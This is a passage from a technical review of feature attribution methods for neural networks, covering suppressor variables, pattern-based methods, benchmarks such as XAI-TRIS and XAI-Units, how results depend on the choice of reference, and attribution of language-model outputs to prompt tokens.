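
PatternNet and PatternAttribution both use the pattern for active units, and each needs one backward pass per explanation. PatternNet computes a gradient with every weight replaced by the corresponding pattern value, to visualize the signal the network detected. PatternAttribution replaces every weight with the weight times the pattern value, which gives contributions to the output. Kindermans and colleagues regard the gradient, the signal and the attribution as complementary because each gives different information about the network.

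They tested this on VGG-16, a 16-layer photograph classifier. In the higher layers, the weight direction captured the signal hardly better than a random direction did. The learned patterns captured far more, and the two-pattern version did best in the final layers. They then replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches. The classifier's confidence fell by far the fastest with the two-pattern version. The ranking from a single pattern per unit beat a random one but did worse than the 0 rule and the weight direction, even though single patterns had captured the signal well in most layers. A good estimate of the signal at each unit therefore doesn't guarantee a good map for the whole network.

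### Which methods give suppressors credit

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. They generated images with known suppressor pixels, trained linear classifiers on them, and found that most of the common attribution methods couldn't distinguish the suppressors from the informative pixels.

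*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) followed this with exact formulas for what each method gives for the best possible linear classifier in a two-feature problem. The target is −1 or 1, the first feature is the target plus noise, and the second is noise correlated with the first feature's noise.

Gradients, LIME, permutation tests, counterfactual explanations, and SHAP with either marginal or conditional removal all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. The pattern method, PatternAttribution, and two methods based on the average output at a given value of one feature gave it zero. In the microphone example, that average is 0 for every value of x2, because the hum doesn't help to predict the voice.

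The suppressor's Shapley value can be zero or non-zero, depending on how subsets of features are scored. If a subset's score is the sum of each feature's weight times its correlation with the target, the suppressor gets zero because it is uncorrelated with the target. If the score comes from a separate model trained on each subset, the suppressor gets a non-zero value.

Wilming and colleagues attribute the successes to using the statistics of the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because conditional removal also uses them and still gives x2 a score of −0.25. That score comes entirely from the order in which x2 is added after x1, when the hum does help to predict the voice. The methods that gave x2 a score of zero don't measure what a feature adds once others are known.

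The paper also incorrectly states that Integrated Gradients gives the suppressor credit whatever the reference. For a linear network, each feature's credit is its weight times its change from the reference. With (2, 2) as the reference, x2 doesn't change and gets 0. A gradient method can therefore give a suppressor no credit if the reference has the same disturbance as the input, but finding such a reference requires knowing which part of the input is disturbance.

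Tests that remove features have the same problem. Setting x2 to 0 raises the example network's mean squared error from 0 to 1, so these tests give higher scores to methods that credit x2.

### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, asked whether these findings extend to non-linear problems. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels and generated 40,000 images for each of several two-class tasks:

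- In the linear task, the image has a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task has the same shapes in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving task, a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, and each is lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

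The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, which creates suppressors. A pixel just outside a shape carries no information about the class, but the network can use it to subtract noise from a pixel inside the shape.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, all with an average accuracy above 80%. They measured how much of the attribution fell on the shapes and how far the rest would have to move to reach them. They compared the methods with four maps that don't depend on the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge-detection filters.

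The methods often failed to do significantly better than random numbers or edge detection. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them on the moving and XOR tasks. Smoothing the noise lowered the scores in most settings, as one would expect if suppressors were receiving attribution that should have gone to the shapes. Networks with similar accuracy also produced very different attribution maps.

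PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but less well on most of the others. They were weakest when the shapes moved. A pattern is an average relationship between a pixel and a unit's output, and it works best if the pixel plays the same role in every image. The two methods scored best of all on the XOR task, but this may be because both shapes are always present in it. Clark and colleagues observe that the methods tend to highlight both shapes whatever the image contains. The XOR result covers only the fully connected network, because of problems training the convolutional one in the software these methods needed.

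The benchmark has limits as a test of attribution in general. Sharp-edged shapes favour edge detectors, and the moving shapes had to be unusually prominent for the networks to learn the task. The benchmark also counts any attribution to background pixels as an error, even if the network uses those pixels. This is reasonable for testing whether a map finds the shapes, but it can penalise a map that correctly describes the network.

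### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues extended the pattern method to non-linear networks by applying it separately around each input. PatternLocal first fits a linear model to the network near the input, using LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient. It then computes the linear model's output, ỹ, for the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input, and finds the pattern

aj = CovΠ(xj, ỹ) / [VarΠ(ỹ) + λ].

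Π marks covariances and variances that use these weights, and λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable when there are few nearby examples. The method uses ỹ instead of the true target because the aim is to explain the network, and a pattern computed with the true target would describe the task.

Their example has two signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d, all independent. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the target is the sign of s1·s2. This is an XOR problem, because the target depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. The function

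f = (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3)

removes the disturbance and equals s1·s2 exactly, so x3 is a suppressor.

Take s1 = 2, s2 = 1 and d = 1, which gives the input (3, 0, 1) and an output of 2. The gradient is

(x2 + x3, x1 − x3, x1 − x2 − 2·x3) = (1, 2, 1),

so the suppressor gets as much credit as x1. If d has a variance of 1, the covariances of x3 with the three features are 1, −1 and 1. The covariance of x3 with the linear model's output is therefore 1·1 + 2·(−1) + 1·1 = 0. The full pattern is (0.2, 0.4, 0), which keeps the ratio between x1 and x2 and removes x3.

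This calculation and the proof in the paper use covariances over all the data, but the method gives more weight to nearby examples, which changes the covariances. With a bell-shaped weighting of standard deviation 1, the pattern becomes about (0.23, 0.35, 0.06), so the suppressor regains some credit. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the weighted examples become equally spread in all directions and the pattern becomes proportional to the gradient, which fully restores the suppressor's credit. A wide neighbourhood keeps suppressors out of the pattern but loses some of the local detail needed to explain a non-linear network.

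In tests on three XAI-TRIS tasks with a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving tasks, although the edge filters matched or beat it when the shapes moved over smoothed noise. In a separate XOR experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed about the same, which is good evidence that it removes suppressors.

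The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are much weaker. In the next table, distance measures how far the credit lies from the lesions, and lower is better in every column. "Top regions" includes only regions with a score above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top regions | Credit outside lesions, all regions | Credit outside lesions, top regions |
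|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

Over all regions, PatternLocal did worse than the Laplace filter. It had the shortest distance only after the cut at 0.9, and even then most of its credit lay outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that people look mainly at the top regions, and point out that PatternLocal scored superpixels, which can't follow a lesion's outline exactly. Still, these numbers don't support their conclusion that the method consistently outperforms the others on both benchmarks.

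PatternLocal also needs two things that many users won't have: enough training data near the input, and features that mean roughly the same thing in every example. Brain scans in a standard position have such features, but holiday photographs don't.

Choosing the settings is a harder problem. For each task and noise level, Gjølbye and colleagues tried 200 combinations and kept the one whose maps best matched the known answers on a validation set. They tuned four settings for PatternLocal and one for LIME, while the plain gradient and DeepLIFT had none. Real data has no known answers to tune against, and the XOR example shows that the width of the neighbourhood can determine whether a suppressor gets credit.

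### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

Haufe and colleagues think an attribution method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically related to the target. They propose this requirement, which they call the statistical association property, because people already read attributions as if it held. If a network uses age only to correct blood pressure, as in their example, a doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that the disease depends on age or that the network is faulty.

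The opposite view, that a score of zero for x2 misdescribes the network, follows from work described in earlier sections. Sarpong and Commey define attribution as dividing up a single prediction, and their definition doesn't involve the target. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input and its reference differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get credit. The inputs (3, 2) and (3, 0) differ only in x2, and the network's outputs are 1 and 3, so a method that always gives x2 zero breaks this rule. Janzing and colleagues' causal defence of marginal removal has the same implication, since changing x2 while leaving x1 alone changes the output.

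Haufe and colleagues reply that suppressors cast doubt on the idea of a network "using" a feature. The output x1 − x2 equals the voice, so it is statistically independent of the hum. Both sides are right, because they are considering different changes. If the machine gets louder, both readings rise by the same amount and the output stays the same, so the network does not depend on the hum. It does depend on the reading x2, because if the second microphone fails, only x2 changes, and the output changes with it.

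The XOR example shows that the association property can be too strict. In that example, x1 alone is unrelated to the target, because s1·s2 is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the value of x1. The same holds for x2. Taken literally, the property would rule out credit for every feature, even though x1 and x2 carry the signals that determine the target. PatternLocal violates the property here by giving credit to both.

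Martin and Haufe concede that checking features one at a time isn't enough. Their method, cc-Shapley, averages over subsets as the Shapley value does, but treats the other features as if someone had set them to their values. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. Ordinary conditional Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because the meal explains a high reading. cc-Shapley gives breakfast a value of zero and assigns the credit to the blood sugar reading, taking the meal into account.

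If x2 is the hum itself, and the hum enters the first microphone, cc-Shapley gives scores of (1.25, 0) at the input (3, 2), compared with (1.25, −0.25) under conditional removal. The cc-Shapley scores add up to 1.25, not to the network's output of 1. The method also needs a causal diagram with no hidden common causes. Because it explains the target instead of the network's output, it is better suited to studying a disease than to checking a particular classifier.

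Someone maintaining a system should give suppressors credit, because a developer who drops unused columns needs to keep every column the network uses. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may need a list of all these features. Suppressors should not get credit when the aim is to find the causes or symptoms of a disease. The same is true when the aim is to find treatments, since changing a suppressor may change the prediction but can't change the disease.

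A high attribution score for sex doesn't tell an auditor whether the network treats sex as evidence about the target or only uses it to correct another feature. Under a rule against any use of sex, the correction is also a violation, so an attribution method should give credit to a feature used this way, called a suppressor. To check a rule against unequal predictions, the auditor has to compare the network's outputs for men and women, and an attribution for one applicant can't replace that comparison.

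The same ambiguity affects debugging. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses watermarks, which people often take as a sign that a classifier has learned a shortcut. But a classifier can also use a watermark as a suppressor, to remove unwanted variation, and attribution methods don't distinguish between these two uses. Testing the classifier on images without the watermark can help. One that relies on it as a shortcut should become less accurate, while one that only subtracts its effect may do just as well, as the microphone network does when the machine is off.

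## How the methods compare when the reference fits the data poorly

No reference or fill-in model fits real data exactly, so anyone choosing a method needs to know how it behaves when the fit is poor. We can calculate this exactly for the simple two-microphone network, which computes x1 − x2, where x1 contains a voice and a hum and x2 contains only the hum. At the input (3, 2), its output is 1.

### Adding 10 to one feature

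Suppose someone adds 10 to the second reading in each recording, much as converting Celsius to kelvins adds 273.15. The input becomes (3, 12). A network trained on these readings can cancel the shift with its bias by computing x1 − x2 + 10, so its output for every recording is the same as before.

| Method | Original readings | 10 added to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
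| Gradient times input | (3, −2) | (3, −12) |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or occlusion, reference of zero | (3, −2) | (3, −12) |
| LRP's 0 rule, bias left out of the denominator | (3, −2) | (−0.33, 1.33) |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or occlusion, reference at the data mean | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Marginal removal | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Conditional removal, accurate fill-in model | (1.25, −0.25) | (1.25, −0.25) |

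After the shift, a reading of zero on the second microphone lies ten standard deviations below its mean. The methods that use zero as a reference compare the input with this unrealistic one, and x2, previously the less important feature, now gets a score four times as large in magnitude as that of x1. Completeness still holds, because the scores of 3 and −12 add up to −9, which is the network's output of 1 minus its output at (0, 0), now 10. The 0 rule reverses both signs because it divides a relevance of 1 in proportion to contributions of 3 and −12. Since their sum is negative, x1 gets a negative share and x2 a positive one.

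Adding a constant to the inputs does not change the gradients, but rescaling the inputs does, as in the example of the quieter second microphone. Neither change affects contributions measured from the data mean.

Because the network here is additive, the methods with a zero reference, apart from the 0 rule, change only the score of x2. When features interact, a poor reference can also distort the scores of other features. For the product x1·x2 at (3, 2), Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives (3, 3). If we add 10 to x2 and the network computes x1·(x2 − 10), the same method gives (−12, 18). The readings of x1 haven't changed, but x2 − 10 is negative along most of the path from zero, so the slope for x1 is also negative there. With the data mean, (0, 10), as the reference, the method still gives (3, 3).

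### A fill-in model with the wrong variance

The second calculation uses the original readings, in which the voice and the hum both have a variance of 1. Suppose the fill-in model puts the hum's variance at 0.25, perhaps because someone fitted it to recordings from a quiet week. When only x1 = 3 is kept, the model attributes a fifth of the reading to the hum instead of half. It fills in x2 with 0.6 on average, so the expected output is 2.4 instead of 1.5. When only x2 is kept, the expected output is still 0.

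| What the fill-in model assumes | Expected output, only x1 kept | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Hum variance 0.25 | 2.4 | (1.7, −0.7) |
| Hum variance 1 (correct) | 1.5 | (1.25, −0.25) |
| Hum variance 2 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Hum variance 4 | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Independent features | 3 | (3, −2) |

A large enough error changes the sign of the second score. The scores sum to 1 in every row, so a completeness check can't detect the error.

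The mean squared gap on held-out data can show that the reference fits the data poorly, if there is a better model to compare it with. With only x1 kept, the gap is 0.68 for the model that assumes a variance of 0.25 and 0.5 for the correct model.

This mistake does not affect marginal removal. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that with a linear model and independent normal features, each attribution depends only on that feature's distance from its mean, so the variances don't matter. (3, −2) is therefore a reliable marginal attribution, but it estimates the conditional values less accurately than any other row of the table.

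Gnasso's test with the wrong copula shows the same shift of credit in estimates of overall importance. On average, the estimate was 0.109 too low for one of the two related features and 0.094 too high for the other, so their total was almost right. The errors for the three unrelated features were at most 0.026.

### Koenen and Wright's simulations

Trained networks are less tidy than these formulas. Koenen and Wright trained networks on data with known effects and compared four groups of methods:

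- Prediction-sensitive methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, measure slopes.
- Fixed-reference methods, such as gradient times input and LRP, have a reference built into their formulas.
- Reference-based methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, let the user choose one. The study tried zeros and the feature means.
- Shapley-based methods average over many references. They include Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's results.

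The outcome was a sum of separate effects,

y = β0 + β1·g(x1) + … + β12·g(x12) + noise,

so the true effect of feature j was βj·g(xj). The function g was a straight line, a piecewise linear curve or a function with jumps. The 12 features were independent and normally distributed, with means anywhere from −2 to 2. In other runs, all 12 were categories with 4 or 12 levels. The researchers repeated each setting 200 times. They scored a method by the correlation, over 1,000 test cases, between a feature's attributions and its true effects.

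They also varied how they prepared the data for the network. They left numerical features unchanged, rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (z-scores), or divided them by the largest absolute value. They encoded categorical features in one of four ways: as a single column of integers (label), a 0/1 column for each level (one-hot), the same with one column fewer (dummy), or the digits of a binary number.

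Gradients did badly throughout. Their correlations with the true effects were erratic, and sometimes negative for categorical features. They were almost bound to fail on linear effects, because the slope is constant while the effect varies from case to case. The version of LRP that weights positive and negative contributions differently also performed close to chance on non-linear effects and dummy-coded categories.

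Gradient times input and the simpler LRP rules nearly matched the best methods on linear effects but fell behind on more complex ones. All the methods with a zero reference got worse on the more complex effects when the numeric features were unscaled or divided by their maximum, because zero was no longer at the centre of the data. Label encoding caused a similar problem. Using the feature means as the reference improved Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which then did about as well as the Shapley-based methods.

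Correlation ignores constant offsets. In the microphone example, adding 10 to x2 lowers its score by 10 in every case, but the correlation with the true effects stays at 1, so the test can't detect that kind of misfit in a linear network. In any exactly additive network, changing the reference shifts Integrated Gradients' scores for a feature only by a constant. Using the feature means as the reference still helped, which suggests that the trained networks had learned some interactions that weren't in the data.

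In a second experiment, four of the 12 features had weak effects (a coefficient of 0.1), four had medium effects (0.4) and four had strong effects (1). The reference-based and Shapley-based methods tracked the effects well, with higher correlations for stronger effects. The Shapley-based methods were somewhat better on weak and medium effects.

### Telling important features from unimportant ones

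The ranking of the methods changed when Koenen and Wright tested how well each method identified the relevant features. Only ten of the 20 features they generated affected the outcome, and they took the ten with the largest absolute scores in each test case. They reported the F1 score, which here equals the share of the ten picks that are right, so guessing scores about 0.5. They averaged it over 500 repetitions for each of several training set sizes.

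The gradient was almost perfect for linear and categorical effects, even with little training data. SmoothGrad was equally good for linear effects but not for categorical ones. Both also did very well on non-linear effects when data were scarce, though the Shapley-based methods did better on larger training sets. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the feature means as reference had been among the best on the first task but were clearly weaker on this one.

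A feature's distance from its reference explains much of the reversal. An important feature whose value is near the mean makes almost no contribution relative to the mean, so it can rank below a useless feature to which the network gives a little weight by accident. The important feature's gradient doesn't shrink in this way. Someone deciding which features to drop could therefore reasonably use gradients, though they would be a poor choice for explaining one applicant's score.

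Both tests compare attributions with the effects in the data, not with what the network learned. For effects with jumps, the networks in the first experiment explained only 57 to 60% of the variation in the outcome, though some of the rest was noise. A correlation may therefore be low partly because of the network's imperfect fit.

These data are favourable to Koenen and Wright's view that the methods' results differ mostly because the references differ, since without interactions there are few other reasons for the results to differ. They acknowledge that they tested only fully connected networks and included no interactions or correlated features.

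### Tests with interactions

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) removed the first of these limits by building small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, so that a wrong attribution couldn't be due to poor training. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. In one test, some features cancel the effect of others, as when a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, a category determines the weight of a number. In a third, zeros carry meaning, such as a heart rate of 0.

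The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one.

| Method | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Meaningful zeros | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
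| DeepLIFT | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.351 | 0.000 / 0.045 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
| LIME without a penalty | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.064 / 0.072 |

A reference of zero fits the data poorly when zero is itself a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of 0. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so it must give that heart rate no credit, even if it strongly affects the network's output. The methods that accept a different reference made no errors on the hand-built network. The trained networks had learned this task poorly, so the results on them are weaker evidence.

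The gradient-based methods handled cancelling features worse in the hand-built network than in the trained ones. In the hand-built network, a cancelled feature switches off a hidden unit, so the gradients become zero and neither feature gets any credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, some of which stay active.

Sampling too few subsets is a likelier cause of KernelSHAP's errors than its linear fit, which is the cause they give. An exact KernelSHAP fit gives the Shapley values for any network, so the linear fit can't be the whole explanation. Estimating the same values from random feature orders also gave far smaller errors.

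The benchmark has its own reference, because Lee and colleagues derived the expected attributions by replacing inputs with a fixed value, usually zero. When inputs interact, people can disagree about the correct attributions even if they use the same reference. Suppose a credit model counts each unit of salary twice for older clients and once for younger ones, and an older client has a salary of 3. Relative to a younger client with no salary, the Shapley values are 4.5 for salary and 1.5 for age. These values would be wrong under a standard that credits salary with the full 6. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) scores methods on an interaction data set by comparing their attributions with gradient times input, computed on the true function, which favours methods that do a similar calculation.

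Interactions also make the choice of comparison group more important. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates the effect of changing a feature in the explained case from the effect of changing it in a background example. The difference between the two is the interaction. In a model of medical insurance costs, the interaction part of smoking's effect changed sign at a body mass index of 30, so a comparison group of heavier people would give smoking a different score. Oh also sorted features by how they act, such as whether other features amplify them or make them redundant. On real tabular datasets, 45 to 57% of feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP scores fell into different categories.

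### Tests with correlated features

Gnasso ran marginal and conditional removal on the same 500 rows of data, using a model that computed 2·x1 + x3. The model ignored x2, which had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The true marginal importances of x1 and x2 are 4 and 0, and the conditional ones are 2.72 and 1.28. Across 60 repetitions, x2 was significant every time under conditional removal and 5% of the time under marginal removal, the rate expected by chance. Both methods worked as intended, but using the wrong one for a question would give a clear, repeatable and misleading answer.

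*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) varied the correlation between features in four simulated examples and reported that leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can substantially underestimate the importance of correlated features. That conclusion also depends on how one defines the credit two features should get for information they share.

How realistic a reference has to be is less clear. Haug and colleagues suspect that some references did badly on their tabular data because those references lie outside the data distribution. That can't be a general rule, since noise did well on photographs even though it lies outside their distribution.

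### When several methods agree

Running several methods and trusting what they agree on doesn't solve the problem, because the methods can share an unsuitable reference. After the shift in the first calculation, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion with zeros all give (3, −12) for this reason.

Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path and a way of removing features. The microphone example suggests that agreement is more convincing when the methods make different assumptions.

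*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found the same problem when scoring features inside a network instead of its inputs. In one part of the network, scores from three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly with the measured effects of intervening on the features.

### How errors carry over

Errors in the subset scores pass into Shapley values in a limited way. If no subset score is off by more than ε, then the change from adding one feature is off by at most 2ε, and so is any average of such changes. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) combines this with the error from sampling M random orders. For n features, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within

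B × √[2 ln(2n/δ) / M] + 2ε

of the true value, where B is the most that adding one feature can change the score. For ten features, B = 1 and a probability of 95%, the first term is 0.11 with 1,000 orders and 0.011 with 100,000. The second term doesn't shrink at all.

The error in each subset score splits in a similar way. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that the expected error is at most √(π/2K), where K is the number of filled-in inputs, plus the fill-in model's own error. With 100 filled-in inputs, the first term is 0.13.

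These are worst cases, and the actual error can be smaller. In the wrong-variance calculation, one subset score was off by 0.9, which allows an error of up to 1.8 in each attribution. The actual error was 0.45 because the other three subset scores were right.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, ask how far attributions can move when the input or the network changes slightly. Let L be the network's steepest slope and C its largest possible output, ignoring the sign. For n features, a small change in the input changes the Shapley values or leave-one-out scores by at most

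- 2√n × L × (size of the change), with a fixed reference or marginal removal,
- 2√n × (L + 2CD) × (size of the change), with conditional removal.

Both sizes are ordinary Euclidean distances. D measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features change with the kept ones. It is 0 for independent features and grows with their correlation. If L = C = 1 and there are two normal features, each with a variance of 1, the factor L + 2CD is 1 when the features are independent, about 4 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 11 at 0.99. Conditional attributions can therefore be fragile when features are strongly correlated, which is when people most want to use them.

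In simulations with a simple classifier, Lin and colleagues found that conditional attributions did become more sensitive as the correlation rose. The theoretical limits held but were loose. For two identical features, the limit is infinite, but the measured changes were modest. They also found that penalising large weights during training made attributions steadier, whichever removal rule they used.

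Their theory also compares ways of summarising the subset scores. Among methods that treat features alike and keep each score between the feature's smallest and largest effect, leave-one-out scores have the largest worst-case error for a given total squared error in the subset scores, and Banzhaf values have the smallest. Among methods that satisfy completeness, Shapley values have the smallest worst-case error. This comparison suits random errors better than errors from a poorly fitting reference, because one wrong correlation can push many subset scores in the same direction.

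The limits assume exact subset scores, so under conditional removal they apply only when the model that fills in the removed features is perfect. They also concern only stability, which doesn't establish correctness, since a method that gave every feature a score of zero would be perfectly stable.

### When the network extrapolates

Conditional removal has the advantage when the network changes instead of the input. Lin and colleagues prove that the attributions for two networks can differ by at most 2√n times the largest difference between the networks' outputs. Conditional removal limits that largest difference to realistic inputs, while a fixed reference or marginal removal includes all possible inputs, even ones that never occur.

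The researchers tested this with two classifiers that relied on different copies of the same feature, like the networks Frye and colleagues described, and so agreed on all real data. The classifiers' conditional attributions were nearly identical, but their marginal attributions could differ widely. The advantage of conditional removal shrank as the researchers lowered the correlation.

The share of filled-in inputs that are realistic determines the size of the risk. Call this share q, and let g be the largest difference between the two networks on realistic inputs. Then their scores for a subset differ by at most

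g × q + 2C × (1 − q).

Suppose the networks' outputs lie between −1 and 1 and never differ by more than 0.01 on realistic inputs. If all the filled-in inputs are realistic, the subset scores differ by at most 0.01. If only 60% are realistic, that limit rises to about 0.81.

A second microphone network also computes x1 − x2, but it outputs 0 whenever the two readings differ by more than 3. The voice is that strong in only 0.3% of recordings, so the two networks almost always give the same output. Marginal removal produces differences above 3 far more often. They occur in half of the filled-in inputs when x1 = 3 is kept and x2 is drawn at random, and in 24% when x2 = 2 is kept and x1 is drawn at random.

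| Network | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | (3, −2) | (1.25, −0.25) |
| x1 − x2, but 0 if the readings differ by more than 3 | (1.59, −0.59) | (1.22, −0.22) |

The marginal scores accurately describe how each network treats mixed inputs. An engineer who expects one microphone to fail may want to know about the cut-off, but these scores would mislead someone who wants to know how the network handles ordinary recordings. Someone can also make an explanation misleading by exploiting the method's use of inputs that never occur in practice.

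### Assumptions, symptoms and checks

Each family has its own signs of a poor fit, and most of the checks need only the network and some held-out data.

| Method | Main assumption | Symptom of misfit | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | The slope near the input also holds for larger changes | A feature that matters gets zero; rankings change with the units | Replace the feature with typical values and watch the output |
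| Gradient times input, LRP's 0 rule | Zero is a sensible reference | Adding a constant to a feature changes its score | Shift the feature, adjust the bias to match and recompute |
| Other LRP rules | The implied root points are sensible | The map hardly changes when one asks about another class | Compare the maps for two classes |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | The chosen reference suits the question; for Integrated Gradients, the slopes along the path are meaningful | Features that match the reference get zero; another reasonable reference changes the ranking | Repeat with several references; plot the output along the path |
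| Expected Gradients | The network behaves sensibly on blends of real examples | Scores vary widely between references | Report the spread as well as the average |
| Occlusion, LIME | The network responds to what is missing, not to the filling | Altered images drift towards a few classes; the filling colour changes the ranking | Compare class frequencies on complete and altered images; try a second filling |
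| Shapley values, marginal removal | The network behaves sensibly on mixed examples | Networks that agree on real data get different scores | Compare the network's outputs on mixed and real examples |
| Shapley values, conditional removal | The fill-in model has the right relationships between features | Credit moves between related features while the total stays the same | Compare fill-in models by their held-out gap, then recompute the scores with the runner-up |

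## Attributing a language model's output to its prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the features to score are these tokens or whole sentences. In tabular data, one can at least hide a feature by replacing it with its average. A prompt has no equivalent, because no word means "nothing is here". Whatever replaces a token is another input with effects of its own.

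The output is different too. A language model predicts one token at a time and adds each to the text before predicting the next. For a prompt p and a response of m tokens r1, …, rm, the log-probability of the response is a sum:

log P(r | p) = Σ log P(rt | p, r1, …, rt−1).

An attribution can explain one term of this sum, the terms for one sentence, or the whole response. Most methods hold the response fixed and measure how much less probable it becomes without part of the prompt. However, earlier tokens in the response can make later ones easy to predict without that part. If a model replies "The bottle. The bottle was too big", the second "bottle" stays easy to predict from the first, even without its source in the prompt. The alternative is to have the model write a new response from the reduced prompt and compare the two texts. This requires no probabilities, but it requires a way to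 judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

### Four ways to remove a word

The answer to the prompt "The bottle didn't fit in the bag because it was too big. What does 'it' mean?" depends on the word "big". If "big" were replaced with "small", "it" would mean the bag instead of the bottle.

| Rule | What the model receives in place of "big" | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing: "because it was too." | The shorter text still works as a prompt |
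| Padding or masking | A special token | The model treats this token as a gap |
| Zeroed embedding | A list of zeros | Zeros are neutral for the network |
| Resampling | "large", "small" or "big" again | The language model's probabilities for the gap are right |

Deleting a word moves all the later words forward, and it can change the prompt's meaning instead of hiding part of it. Without "didn't", the prompt means that the bottle fit.

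Replacing a word with a special token keeps the other words in place. Some models learn during training that a mask token stands for a hidden word. Models that generate text usually don't learn this about padding tokens, because training hides padding from them. Zeroing a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, replaces it with a list that belongs to no token.

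These three rules each compare the prompt with one fixed reference, which may be strange. Resampling produces normal text, but it is a form of conditional removal and has the same weakness. If the model usually puts "big" or "large" back, the average output barely changes.

### Language models as fill-in models

Resampling words became popular in work on text classifiers. Harbecke and Alt objected in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) that removing words produces ungrammatical inputs. They proposed drawing likely replacements from a language model and subtracting the average output over these replacements from the original output. Kim and colleagues proposed much the same method in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization* (2020) and reported that it found important words better than erasing words did.

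Pham and colleagues disputed this in *Double Trouble* (2021). Kim and colleagues' test had filled the gaps left by removed words with the same kind of language model that their method used, which favoured the method. Using six measures and three data sets, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that the method beat plain leave-one-out scores. One reason was that the method gives a highly predictable word a score near zero, however much the classifier depends on it.

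Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the idea to generated text and use the model under study as its own fill-in model. They record a response r, then put every token w in the vocabulary into the gap in turn. Each candidate gets a weight B(w), which is proportional to

P(w | earlier words) × P(later words | earlier words, w).

The second factor is necessary because a language model's next-token probabilities take only the earlier words into account. The attribution of the original token is

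A = log [ P(r | p) / Σ B(w) × P(r | p with w in the gap) ].

Suppose the model answers "the bottle" with a probability of 0.9 if the word is "big" or "large", and 0.1 if it is "small". If "small" has a weight of 0.25 and the other two share the rest, the average probability is 0.7 and "big" scores log(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25. If a later sentence repeated that "it" was big, "small" might have a weight of only 0.01. The score for "big" would then fall to about 0.01, even if the answer still depended on that word just as much.

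Shilpika and colleagues partly address this by also computing the entropy of the weights, which measures how many replacements are plausible. When a score is near zero, low entropy means that the context already implies the token, while high entropy means that many other tokens would fit and the choice hardly affects the response. The entropy still can't show how the model would respond to an unlikely word.

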